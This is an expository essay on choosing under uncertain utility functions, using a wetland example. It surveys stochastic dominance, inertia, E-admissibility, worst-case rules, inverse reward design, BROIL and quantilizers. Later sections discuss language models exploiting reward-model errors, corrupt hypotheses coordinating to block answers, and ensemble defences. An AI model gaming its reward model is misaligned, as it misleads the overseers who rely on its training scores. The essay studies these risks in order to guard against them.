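Economists and statisticians already used two rankings of this kind. Suppose the outcomes are amounts of money, and we know only that the right utility function never treats more money as worse. *U* then contains every increasing function, and the shared ranking is *first-order stochastic dominance*. One lottery dominates another if, for every amount *x*, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving *x* or more. An even chance of 20 or 60 dominates an even chance of 10 or 50. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, describe the resulting choice rule, which dismisses any action that another available action strictly dominates. The rule suits someone who knows the probabilities and the order of the outcomes but not how much better one outcome is than another.

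If the utility function also has diminishing returns, *U* contains only the increasing concave functions, and the shared ranking is *second-order stochastic dominance*. One lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every amount *x*, its average shortfall below *x* is no larger than the other's. A sure 50 dominates an even chance of 0 or 100 in the second-order sense, but not in the first-order sense, because the gamble gives a better chance of receiving 60 or more.

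Knowing more about the utility function thus makes it possible to rank more options, but even the second-order test fails to rank some pairs that seem easy. It cannot rank a 99.9% chance of a million against a sure payoff of 1, because a concave function may be almost flat above 1, where extra money adds almost no utility. Few people have values like that, and someone who could rule out such functions could rank the two.

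### Staying with the default

An incomplete ranking may not pick out an action. For such cases, the economist Truman Bewley proposed *inertia*, which means keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better on every view the decision maker takes seriously. His theory concerned people with a known utility function and several possible probability distributions. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in beliefs and contrasts it with indecisiveness in tastes. The landowner's problem is indecisiveness in tastes, but the rule works the same way for both.

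The landowner's default is to do nothing. She farms the edge because that is better than doing nothing under both candidate utilities. She rejects draining because it is worse than doing nothing under u2, and she would reject it again if the farmed edge became her new default.

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, presents inertia as a form of caution, since there seems little reason to leave the status quo if one might end up worse off. Inertia also prevents a person with incomplete preferences from making a series of decisions that contradict one another. If her range of views is narrower, she can compare more alternatives with the status quo and will be more willing to leave it.

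The same paper notes that the rule gives no guidance when several alternatives beat the status quo. Suppose the landowner could also graze sheep on the edge, for a utility of 20 under u1 and 60 under u2. Grazing and farming would then both beat doing nothing, but neither would beat the other. Inertia would keep her doing whichever she started first.

A more serious problem is that the rule protects the default, whatever it is. Suppose a previous owner signed a drainage contract, and the work will go ahead unless the landowner cancels it. Under u1 draining is better than either alternative, so neither alternative beats it under both candidates, and by the rule she should let the contractor drain the wetland. The outcomes and the candidates are the same as before, and only the default has changed. Inertia is therefore cautious only when the default is safe, and the rule includes no test for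 that.

### Levi's E-admissibility

The philosopher Isaac Levi gives the default no special standing. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he distinguishes two kinds of people who cannot state a single probability. The first kind are committed to an exact number but have not worked out what it is, and they must make all their decisions as if some one number were right. The second kind regard several numbers as permissible, and they need only choose an action that is *E-admissible*, meaning that it has the highest expected utility under at least one permissible combination of probabilities and utilities. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) draw a related distinction between people who are indecisive and people whose complete preferences an observer only partly knows.

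Draining is E-admissible because it is best under u1, and the edge is E-admissible because it is best under u2. Doing nothing is not E-admissible, because the edge is better under every candidate utility function. The landowner may therefore still drain, but Levi allows a second test, *security*, which selects the E-admissible action with the highest minimum expected utility. The minimum is −400 for draining and 30 for the edge, so this test selects the edge.

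The second test is optional, and Levi allows other tests in its place. He describes it as an expression of what the person cares about, not as a pessimistic estimate of the probabilities. All the caution in the landowner's case comes from this test, so a landowner who cares little for security may drain the wetland without violating Levi's theory.

Levi's rule and inertia can also conflict. Suppose two neighbours each offer the landowner a deal and she can accept only one. The first deal is worth 55 under u1 and −45 under u2. The second is worth −45 under u1 and 55 under u2. Refusing both is worth 0. (The numbers are Levi's, though he used them for two states of the world.) Each deal is worse than refusing under one of the candidates, so under inertia she refuses both. But whatever weights she puts on the candidates, one of the deals has an expected utility of at least 5, so refusing is never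 best and Levi's rule forbids it.

If each deal were worth 10 less under both candidates, equal weights would give both deals an expected utility of −5, and refusing would become E-admissible. In both versions, each pair of options taken by itself is unranked. Levi uses this to criticise *maximality*, a weaker rule that Amartya Sen and Peter Walley favour. Maximality forbids an action only if some other single action beats it under every candidate, so it permits refusing in both versions, even though refusing is E-admissible only in the second.

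The dispute disappears if the landowner can toss a coin to decide which deal to accept. In the original version, the coin toss is worth 5 under each candidate, so it beats refusing on every view. Levi answers that such mixtures are rarely available, because otherwise nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. This reply seems weak when the person deciding can easily toss a coin.

E-admissibility permits a compromise only if some weighted average of the candidate utilities ranks it at least joint best. In an example from *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006), two allies must jointly decide whether to stay in a war, leave at once, or withdraw in phases. One ranks staying first and leaving at once last, and the other ranks them the other way round. Each gives the best option a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. The allies may choose the phased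 withdrawal if both score it at 0.5 or above, because equal weights then make it at least a joint winner. If both score it below 0.5, they may not choose it, because no weighted average makes it best. Levi counts the weighted averages as permissible because they preserve every ranking on which the allies agree. Farming the edge is permissible without any averaging, since it is already best under u2.

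Oddly, the security test can make it permissible to accept the first neighbour's deal only because a second deal is available. If the landowner could only accept or refuse the first deal, both options would be E-admissible, and the security test would select refusing, at 0 against −45. With the second deal available, refusing is no longer E-admissible, and the two deals tie on security, so the landowner may accept either. Levi accepts such reversals as the natural result of options that cannot be compared.

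A more permissive rule treats one action as at least as good as another whenever *some* candidate ranks it that way. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) discusses Lehrer and Teper's equivalent rule for probabilities, which restores completeness but gives up transitivity. In the wetland case, doing nothing is at least as good as draining because of u2, and draining is at least as good as farming the edge because of u1. But neither candidate ranks doing nothing at least as high as farming the edge.

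### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Machine learning researchers have developed a version of the unanimity rule in which the default is to ask a question. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework in which a learner receives a series of inputs and, for each one, must either predict the answer or reply "I don't know". It sees the true answer only if it replies "I don't know". With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate.

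The simplest method is to keep a list of hypotheses and predict only when they all agree. When they disagree, the learner asks for the correct answer and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with *N* hypotheses asks at most *N* − 1 questions. The standard analysis assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) makes explicit.

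That bound can be enormous. For example, suppose a lock with 20 switches opens at only one setting, and a learner must predict whether each setting will open it. There are about a million hypotheses, one per setting. Each new setting produces a disagreement, because one hypothesis implies that it will open the lock and all the others imply that it won't, so the learner may have to ask roughly a million questions. A learner that always predicted "shut" would make one mistake, and whether the questions are worth asking depends on how bad that mistake would be.

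In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski discusses a similar *consensus algorithm* as a defence against hypotheses that predict well until a wrong prediction would do the most harm. The system gives a probability only if its leading hypotheses agree on it to within a small tolerance. Even if 99 of 100 hypotheses are corrupt and coordinate, they can't make the system give a false answer, because the good hypothesis won't agree with it. By disagreeing with the good hypothesis, however, they can choose when to block its answer, which Demski finds concerning.

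Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, soften the demand for unanimity. They combine *k* generative models, of which at least *s* are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then accepts the output with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give the output) / (average of all *k* probabilities)

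The algorithm abstains if it has accepted nothing after *R* rounds. Suppose two of three models are safe. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.001, the algorithm has about a 1% chance of accepting it. It always accepts an output to which all three give the same probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If each safe model produces something unsafe one time in a million and *R* is 10, that chance is at most ten in a million, whatever the third model does.

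The chance of abstaining is (1 − *Z*)^*R*, where *Z* measures how far the models overlap. When *R* is 10, this chance is about 3% if *Z* is 0.3 and about 90% if *Z* is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They also accept that the method may discard the best answer, because it cannot distinguish a brilliant idea that only one model has from a malicious output that only one model produces. If only one model can be assumed safe, a single bad model can force the system to abstain.

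A farming program that followed the consensus rule would farm the edge without asking and consult the landowner before draining. Consulting is better than keeping the default because the answer can settle the disagreement. But the rule ignores the drawbacks of asking. Even with a weight of 0.99 on u1, when the answer is worth little, the program would ask no matter how much harm the delay did.

### Which candidates get a veto

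Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the list of candidates grows, because adding a candidate can remove a shared ranking but never create one. If each candidate independently had a 90% chance of ranking one action above another, ten candidates would all share that ranking about 35% of the time, and fifty would about 0.5% of the time.

A single mistaken candidate can therefore block a good action. Suppose the landowner adds a third utility function, u3, under which any farming near the wetland is slightly wrong, so that farming the edge is worth −1 and draining −1,000. Farming the edge no longer beats doing nothing under every candidate, so inertia keeps her doing nothing, however far-fetched u3 is. Levi's rule would still permit farming the edge but would now also permit doing nothing. The security test would then select doing nothing, because its worst case is 0 and the worst case for farming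 the edge is −1, even though farming the edge gains 40 and 30 under the other two utility functions.

The rule can also lead someone to refuse a series of offers that are good when taken together. If the landowner could accept both neighbours' deals, the pair would be worth 10 under each candidate. But if she considers them one at a time and refuses any deal that might leave her worse off, she gets nothing. Walley raised this worry about cautious choice. Levi replies that someone who expects both offers should evaluate them as a package, and that someone who doesn't expect the second has nothing to worry about when she refuses the first. But someone who doesn't foresee the second offer can't evaluate the package, and if her choices come one at a time, she may refuse many such pairs.

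The natural response to u3 is to leave it off the list as too implausible, which means giving it a weight, if only a rough one. Demski's algorithm also weights candidates when it uses only the *leading* hypotheses.

A landowner willing to go that far can use a range of weights instead of an exact one. If she is sure only that the weight on u1 lies between 0.80 and 0.87, with the rest on u2, she can rank the edge above draining because it has a higher expected utility throughout that range. If her range is 0.85 to 0.95, the edge has the higher expected utility at the low end and draining has it at the high end, so the two remain unranked.

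## Guarding against the worst candidate

The shared ranking does not help the landowner choose between draining and farming the edge, but she still has to choose. One way to rank every pair of actions is to judge each action mainly by the candidate that rates it lowest. Levi allowed such a test as an optional second step, while many economists, operations researchers and computer scientists use it as the main rule.

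### Four protective rules

Under the *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, the landowner chooses the option whose lowest utility is highest. She therefore farms the edge, whose lowest utility is 30, compared with 0 for doing nothing and −400 for draining. The rule doesn't use her weights, so she would farm the edge whether she gave u2 a weight of one half or one in a billion.

Under *minimax regret*, she picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret under a candidate is how much less utility it gives than the best available action. Draining's largest regret is 430, if u2 is right, and the edge's is 60, if u1 is right, so she again picks the edge.

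These two rules can disagree when the worst outcome is mild. If draining were worth −10 under u2 instead of −400, the worst-case rule would still favour the edge, because draining's lowest utility would still be below the edge's. But minimax regret counts a missed gain as much as a harm, so it would favour draining, whose largest regret would be only 40, against 60 for the edge.

*Robust satisficing* means choosing the action that achieves a good enough result under the widest range of assumptions. Suppose the landowner would be content with an expected utility of 25. If *q* is the weight on u2, draining scores 100 − 500*q*, which is at least 25 only if *q* is at most 0.15. She estimates *q* at 0.1, so draining falls short if her estimate is too low by more than 0.05. The edge scores 40 − 10*q*, which is never below 30, so it is good enough at every weight.

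Draining becomes the more robust action once the target exceeds about 38.8. If she needed 45, perhaps to pay off a debt, the edge would fall short at every weight, while draining would reach 45 as long as *q* was at most 0.11.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average utility over the worst part of the probability distribution, such as the worst tenth. Since u2 has a weight of 0.1 and assigns lower utility to both draining and the edge than u1 does, CVaR over the worst tenth is the utility under u2, which is −400 for draining and 30 for the edge.

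| Action | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Highest weight on u2 at which expected utility reaches 25 | Average over the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it | −400 | 430 | 0.15 | −400 |
| Farm only the edge | 30 | 60 | 1 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | none | 0 |

Unlike the worst-case rule, CVaR depends on the weights. If the landowner gave u2 a weight of only 0.01, the worst tenth would contain one part u2 and nine parts u1. Draining would then score 50 and the edge 39, so she would drain. CVaR also depends on how much of the distribution counts as the worst part. With the original weights, draining overtakes the edge once that part covers about 82% of the probability, and at 100% CVaR is expected utility.

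### Where to put the zero

The wetland example sets the value of doing nothing to zero under both candidates. Choosing a different zero would not change the ranking by average value, because adding a constant to all the values under one candidate changes every action's average by the same amount. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a paper about robots whose stated goals may be wrong, points out that this choice can change the ranking under the worst-case rule. If one action has a value of zero under every candidate, the rule will select it unless some other action has a value above zero under all of them.

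Suppose the landowner measures each option's utility relative to draining. Draining is then worth 0 under both candidates, the edge is worth −60 under u1 and 430 under u2, and doing nothing is worth −100 and 400. The lowest values are 0, −60 and −100, so the worst-case rule now favours draining, although the differences between the options are unchanged under each candidate. Averaging over the worst tenth gives the same three numbers, so CVaR favours draining too. The choice of zero point affects the decision here as the default does under inertia, where a drainage contract was enough to make the landowner let the work go ahead.

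Minimax regret avoids this problem because it measures each candidate's values from the best action available under that candidate. The landowner doesn't have to choose a zero. She still needs a common unit, since doubling all the values under u1 would double the edge's largest regret to 120.

### Cautious expected utility

Some economists have worked out what a person's preferences must be like for her to follow a worst-case rule. In 2002 Fabio Maccheroni studied someone who values a lottery *p* at its lowest expected utility over a set *T* of utility functions:

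V(*p*) = min over *v* in *T* of E[*v* | *p*]

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2014), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, quote his interpretation that "the most pessimist of her selves gets the upper hand over the others". One of his main conditions weakens independence. Mixing two lotteries with the best possible outcome, in the same proportion, must leave their ranking unchanged, but mixing them with some other outcome may reverse it. This is because a mixture can change which candidate is the most pessimistic, unless all the candidates give the added outcome the same utility.

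Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the minimum over certainty equivalents instead of utilities. The certainty equivalent *c*(*p*, *v*) is the sure amount of money that the utility function *v* ranks equal to the lottery *p*. Under their *Cautious Expected Utility*, the value of a lottery is

V(*p*) = inf over *v* in *W* of *c*(*p*, *v*), where *c*(*p*, *v*) = *v*⁻¹(E[*v* | *p*])

(The infimum, "inf", is the minimum whenever there is one.) In their example, a lottery pays $0 or $10,000 with equal probability. Someone isn't sure exactly what it is worth to her, but thinks any amount from $3,500 to $4,500 is plausible. If she is cautious, she will pay at most $3,500 for it.

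Since values under every candidate are now measured in dollars, rescaling a utility function or moving its zero makes no difference. A sure amount of money is worth the same under every candidate, so caution lowers only the value of gambles. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues designed the model to explain why people are especially attracted to sure amounts, as in the Allais experiment.

The most cautious candidate can differ between lotteries. Suppose the two candidates are −exp(−0.0002*x*) and *x*^0.8, where *x* is in dollars. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,904 under the exponential function and $3,026 under the power function. A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth about $583 under the exponential function and $535 under the power function, so the power function is more cautious here. If one candidate always gave the lowest figure, the person would behave exactly like someone who had only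 that utility function. If all the candidates are convex, she will seek out risks despite her caution.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also connect their rule to incomplete preferences. Consider someone who ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every candidate. A *cautious completion* of her preferences keeps all these rankings, and it ranks a sure amount above a lottery whenever she cannot rank the lottery at least as high as that amount. It must also be complete and transitive, rank more money above less, and rank each lottery equal to some sure amount. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that the only cautious completion is Cautious Expected Utility with the same set of candidates.

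She already ranks the lottery at least as high as a sure amount *x* exactly when every candidate's certainty equivalent is at least *x*, that is, when the lowest one is. If *x* is larger than the lowest certainty equivalent, she takes the sure amount. The lottery's value must therefore be its lowest certainty equivalent.

This explains how someone who declines to rank everything could still choose by a worst-case rule. It is less persuasive as a reason to choose that way, because the completion assumes that a person in doubt should take the sure amount. The landowner also has no sure amount of money among her options, so she would first have to work out what each action is worth in money under each candidate.

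### Cautious prices for goods

*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) extends the model to goods. Suppose someone thinks a mug may be worth $1 or $2. If she is considering buying it, the worst case is that it is worth only $1, so she will pay at most $1. If she already owns it and is considering selling, the worst case is that it is worth $2, so she will accept no less than $2. At a price of $1.50 she would neither buy nor sell.

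Economists call this gap the endowment effect and usually explain it by assuming that losses matter more to people than equal gains. In the mug example both candidates treat gains and losses alike, so the gap comes entirely from uncertainty combined with caution. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite studies in which the gap is smaller for familiar goods and for people who know the market price, as the model predicts. Under this rule, what someone considers safe depends on what she already has. A wetland has no close market price, so an owner who followed the rule might demand far more to give it up than she would have paid to acquire it.

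They also consider the objection that taking the minimum is too pessimistic. They reply that the set contains only utility functions the person takes seriously, and that she can be mildly cautious by mixing each candidate with a central one and taking the minimum over the mixtures. Suppose the landowner uses her mean utility as the centre and gives each candidate a share *g* of the mixture. Draining's lowest score is then 50 − 450*g* and the edge's is 39 − 9*g*. The edge scores higher once *g* exceeds about 0.025, so very mild caution is enough in her case.

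### Preference robust optimisation

Operations researchers apply the worst-case rule to practical problems such as investing a client's savings. In *preference robust optimisation*, an adviser keeps a set *U* of all the utility functions that fit what the client has revealed so far. The adviser then chooses the decision *z* that solves

max over *z* of min over *u* in *U* of E[*u*(*f*(*z*, ξ))]

where *f* is the payoff, which depends on the decision and on random events ξ, such as market returns.

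Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, build the set of candidate utility functions from the client's choices between lotteries and from general properties such as risk aversion. This extends stochastic dominance, because those choices can rule out some of the functions that dominance would include. Armbruster and Delage show how to solve the resulting problems efficiently, including a version that maximises the lowest certainty equivalent, and apply the method to a portfolio.

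Armbruster and Delage argue that it is risky to rely on a single utility function fitted to the answers and ignore other plausible functions close to it, as Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) report in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*. The paper also describes an approach by Hu and Mehrotra, who treat the utility function as if it were a cumulative probability distribution, since both can rise from 0 to 1. Hu and Mehrotra define the set of plausible utility functions by conditions like those that statisticians place on the moments of a distribution, and solve the worst-case problem as a linear program.

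If the adviser knows little about the client, the set of candidate utility functions is large, and the decision has to guard against functions that may be nothing like the client's own. Recent work tries to reduce this over-caution by asking better questions and by limiting how bad the worst case can be.

Chen and colleagues ask about the amount of money whose utility is least certain. Suppose payoffs run from $0, with a utility of 0, to $100, with a utility of 1. The adviser knows that the client is risk-averse and that her utility function is never more than twice as steep as the straight line between those points. The utility of $50 could then be anything from 0.5 to 1, and no other amount has a wider range. The adviser offers her a choice between $50 for sure and a 75% chance of $100. If she takes the $50, its utility is at least 0.75, and if she takes the gamble, it is at most 0.75.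 Either answer halves the range for $50, and the next question is about whichever amount then has the widest range.

They proved that, under moderate conditions, this procedure eventually leaves only the true utility function. They know of no such guarantee for the common methods that choose questions partly at random. In their tests, the set of possible utility functions also shrank much faster than with those methods. Speed matters because answering questions takes time and effort, and people may answer less carefully when asked too many.

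The proof assumes that the client has a fixed utility function and that only the adviser is ignorant of it. The landowner's position is harder because she may doubt whether her preferences reflect what the wetland is really worth. Questions can reveal what she currently prefers, but her answers cannot resolve that doubt.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, assume only that the client's utility function never decreases, so she need not be risk-averse. They represent the possible functions as points in a many-sided region. With each question, they try to cut the region near its centre, across its longest direction, and the answer shows which piece to keep. In one test with a simulated client, the largest gap between the central function and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.191 after 10 questions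 and 0.056 after 50. Yet the widest range among the remaining functions was 0.994 after 10 questions, 0.424 after 50 and 0.293 after 100. The adviser can therefore have a good estimate of the utility function while the worst case is still far from it.

Zhang and colleagues use a parameter γ to limit how far the worst-case function may depart from this central estimate. At γ = 1 the adviser guards against every remaining function. At lower values it guards against a narrower range, which makes it less cautious but also less protected, because the range may exclude the true function.

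They tested the method on ten financial indices, using monthly data from 2015 to 2019. Each month they chose a portfolio based on the previous 24 months of returns and recorded how it did the following month. They again simulated the client, so they could compare the results with those of a portfolio chosen using the true utility function. After 50 questions, the results were close to that benchmark for every value of γ with two utility functions that were convex for losses and concave for gains. With a concave utility function, the results departed noticeably from the benchmark when γ = 1 but stayed closer when γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

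The level of caution mattered more when the questions were less informative. With an older method, 30 questions and no knowledge of the utility function's shape, the fully cautious portfolio ended with less wealth than the moderately cautious ones. This is weak evidence about investing in general, because it covers 36 months of returns and treats a volatility index and three Treasury yields as if they were assets. Still, it illustrates that full protection sacrifices the most wealth when the adviser knows least about the client.

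### Inverse reward design

Robot designers have a similar problem, because the reward function they write may leave out something they care about. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that the robot treat the written function as evidence about the true one and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Their example is a designer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She designs the proxy with training maps of grass and dirt in mind and never thinks about lava. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps as one that rewards it. Her proxy therefore tells the robot nothing about how she feels about lava, whatever number it happens to contain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as

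P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward from following the proxy on the training maps)

where β measures how good Alice is at designing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true reward function.

By the averaging identity, a robot that maximised expected reward under that distribution would act on the mean reward function and ignore its uncertainty, so the distribution alone would not keep it off the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore drew a sample of possible reward functions and had the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward. In a simulated grid world called Lavaland, they trained the robot on maps without lava and tested it on maps with 5% lava. It avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the proxy literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for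 lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into known terrain types. The classifier's labels are not a linear function of the raw readings, which made it harder for the robot to find reward functions that matched the proxy's behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about them.

The robot was tested with two versions of the worst case. It could find the single reward function that was worst for the whole route, or the worst one for each step separately. The step-by-step version was more cautious and much more reliable. For that version, each dangerous terrain must be penalised by at least one function in the sample, but no single function has to penalise them all.

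The researchers also had to choose a zero point for the rewards. They tried measuring rewards from the robot's starting position, from its average behaviour in training and from the other routes it could take. Average training behaviour worked best, and it made a robot in doubt try to act much as it had in training. They think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the best zero point to vary from case to case.

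The robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. Their method also depends on the prior including something close to the true reward function, because taking the minimum would not help if no candidate penalised lava.

### Balancing the mean and the worst cases

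Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that attending only to unlikely bad cases can produce absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, is for a robot that learns from human demonstrations. Many reward functions could explain the same demonstrations, so the robot assigns them probabilities. It then chooses the policy that maximises

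λ × (mean performance) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of performance)

The user chooses λ between 0 and 1. A self-driving car that sees a strange object on the road should use a low λ, while a vacuum cleaner that meets a new carpet pattern can use a higher one. If the landowner uses the worst tenth, draining scores 450λ − 400 and the edge scores 30 + 9λ, so she should drain only if λ is above about 0.975.

Brown and colleagues use CVaR rather than the better-known *value at risk*, which is the cutoff where the worst cases begin. At the 90% level, draining has a value at risk of 100, because the landowner has a 90% chance of getting at least that much. The figure would stay at 100 however terrible the remaining 10% was. Value at risk is also computationally hard to optimise. CVaR avoids both problems. For a finite list of reward functions, they compute it as

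CVaR = max over σ of (σ − E[max(0, σ − *X*)] / (1 − α))

Here *X* is the policy's performance and 1 − α is the size of the worst part. For draining, with α = 0.9 and σ = 100, the formula gives 100 − (0.1 × 500)/0.1 = −400. If the robot knows how its actions affect its surroundings, and there are finitely many states and actions, linear programming can find the best policy.

A second version of BROIL measures performance relative to the human demonstrator's, which counts as zero. In experiments, BROIL achieved better expected returns and robustness than earlier methods that either ignored risk or guarded against it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and to robots that have no model of how their surroundings will respond.

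Work that followed Inverse Reward Design has not always kept the worst-case rule. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combines the proxies into one distribution over reward functions. The robot then plans with the mean reward function, though the paper mentions risk-averse planning as an alternative. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses the same model of the designer and allows any set of true reward functions for which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) returns to cautious planning and looks for policies whose reward varies little across the likely reward functions.

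More recently, researchers have applied these ideas to language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. One defence is to train several reward models and give each answer the average of their scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

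### A softer worst case

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of these scores from one formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method just described.) They imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the possible rewards but has to pay for doing so. If the original distribution is *P*, the adversary chooses a new distribution *Q* to minimise

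E_Q[*r*] + B × KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)

Here *r* is the reward, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *Q* is from *P*. The number B sets the price of changing the probabilities. The adversary's best choice is to multiply each probability by exp(−*r*/B) and rescale so that they add up to 1. The resulting score is

−B log E[exp(−*r*/B)]

The score is close to the minimum when B is near zero and approaches the mean as B becomes very large, because a larger B penalizes changes to the probabilities more heavily.

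For the wetland, the possible rewards of an action are its utilities under u1 and u2. At B = 100, the adversary responds to draining by raising the weight on u2 from 0.1 to about 0.94. Draining then scores −176 and the edge scores 39. At B = 2000, the adversary raises the weight on u2 only to about 0.125, so draining scores 44 and the edge scores 39. The two actions score the same when B is about 1,150. The edge's score hardly changes because u1 and u2 give it nearly the same utility, so the adversary gains little by changing the weights.

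If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the score equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2B. Hahami and colleagues recommend this simpler formula when there are only a few reward models, because a small sample gives little information about the rest of the distribution's shape. The simpler formula can be too pessimistic when B is small. At B = 20, it gives draining a score of −512.5, which is lower than draining's utility under either candidate, while the exact formula gives about −354.

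The user still has to choose B. In language model training, developers already penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set B equal to the strength of that penalty, but they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not be equal.

They also derive a formula with the opposite sign, B log E[exp(*r*/B)], from a form of Bayesian inference without an adversary. Under this formula, uncertainty raises an action's score, and at B = 100 draining scores about 90. Uncertainty about rewards therefore justifies pessimism only when there is also a reason to expect harmful errors. An agent that searches hard for highly rated actions has such a reason, because it is especially likely to find actions whose ratings are too high. This argument is much weaker for the landowner, who has only three actions to compare.

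### Armstrong's objection to the minimum

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that maximising the minimum can require enormous sacrifices for almost nothing. In his mixture of candidate utilities, some variables may be necessary for anything else to have value. Suppose one of these is already below zero. Under the candidates that treat it as necessary, the linear variables, which are good in proportion to their amount, are worth nothing. Those candidates determine the minimum, so the agent would give up nearly all the value of the linear variables, however great, for an infinitesimal chance of bringing the necessary variable back above zero.

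The rule also ignores how unlikely it is that a particular variable matters. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion possibly necessary variables, only one of which is really necessary. An agent that maximised the minimum would refuse to let any of them fall below zero, as if they were all necessary.

The same thing can happen to the landowner. Suppose she adds a candidate u3, under which her family did something terrible to the land long ago, so that draining, farming the edge and doing nothing are all worth −1,000. She could also give the farm away, which is worth −900 under u1 and u2 and −999.999 under u3. The worst-case rule selects giving it away because that option has the highest minimum, although it is only 0.001 better than the others under u3. The rule would still select it if draining were worth a million under u1.

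The other rules are less vulnerable. Suppose she gives u3 a weight of 0.001, taken from u1. The average over the worst tenth is then about 20 for the edge and −901 for giving the farm away. The soft formula with B = 100 gives about −312 and −900. Minimax regret also ranks the edge higher, because its largest regret is still 60, while giving the farm away has a regret of 1,000 under u1. Her choice makes almost no difference under u3, so every action has almost no regret under that candidate.

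CVaR and the soft formula avoid the sacrifice because they account for how unlikely u3 is. Armstrong would say that anyone willing to use weights this way should also include the reasons for caution in the average. A landowner without weights cannot follow that advice or use either rule, but she can still compare regrets.

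## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Neither averaging nor the worst-case rule protects the landowner against a harm that every candidate on her list leaves out, such as a flood in the villages downstream. Another approach replaces the list with one proxy utility and a *base distribution*, a trusted way of choosing actions such as copying a careful neighbour. She then optimises the proxy, but only within a limited distance of the base distribution. Careful people avoid many disasters that nobody thinks to write down, so someone who acts much as they do should avoid most of those disasters too.

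### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this idea a precise form. In MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing her work, the institute describes an agent that picks at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution, ranked by utility. Taylor called it a *quantilizer*. For a number *q* between 0 and 1, a *q*-quantilizer follows four steps:

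1. Start with the base distribution *D*, which gives each action *a* a probability *D*(*a*).
2. Rank the actions by their expected utility under the proxy.
3. Working down from the best, collect actions until their probabilities under *D* add up to *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, collect only part of its probability.
4. Divide the collected probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1, and choose an action at random with those probabilities.

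With *q* = 1 the agent simply copies the base. As *q* approaches 0, it takes the best action that the base ever takes.

Suppose a careful owner of similar land would do nothing with probability 0.50, farm the edge with probability 0.49 and drain with probability 0.01. The landowner uses these probabilities as her base, with u1 as her proxy and *q* = 0.1. Draining ranks first under u1 and supplies 0.01 of the required 0.1, and farming the edge supplies the other 0.09. Dividing by 0.1 gives a probability of 0.1 that she drains and 0.9 that she farms the edge, whereas a maximiser of u1 would always drain.

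Because of the last step, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base. Let *c*(*a*) be a cost that the proxy leaves out. It can be anything, as long as it is never negative. Writing *Q*(*a*) for the quantilizer's probabilities,

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base, and this bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If u2 is right, draining does 400 units of harm. The careful owner's expected harm is then 0.01 × 400 = 4, the 0.1-quantilizer's is 0.1 × 400 = 40, which equals the bound, and the maximiser's is 400.

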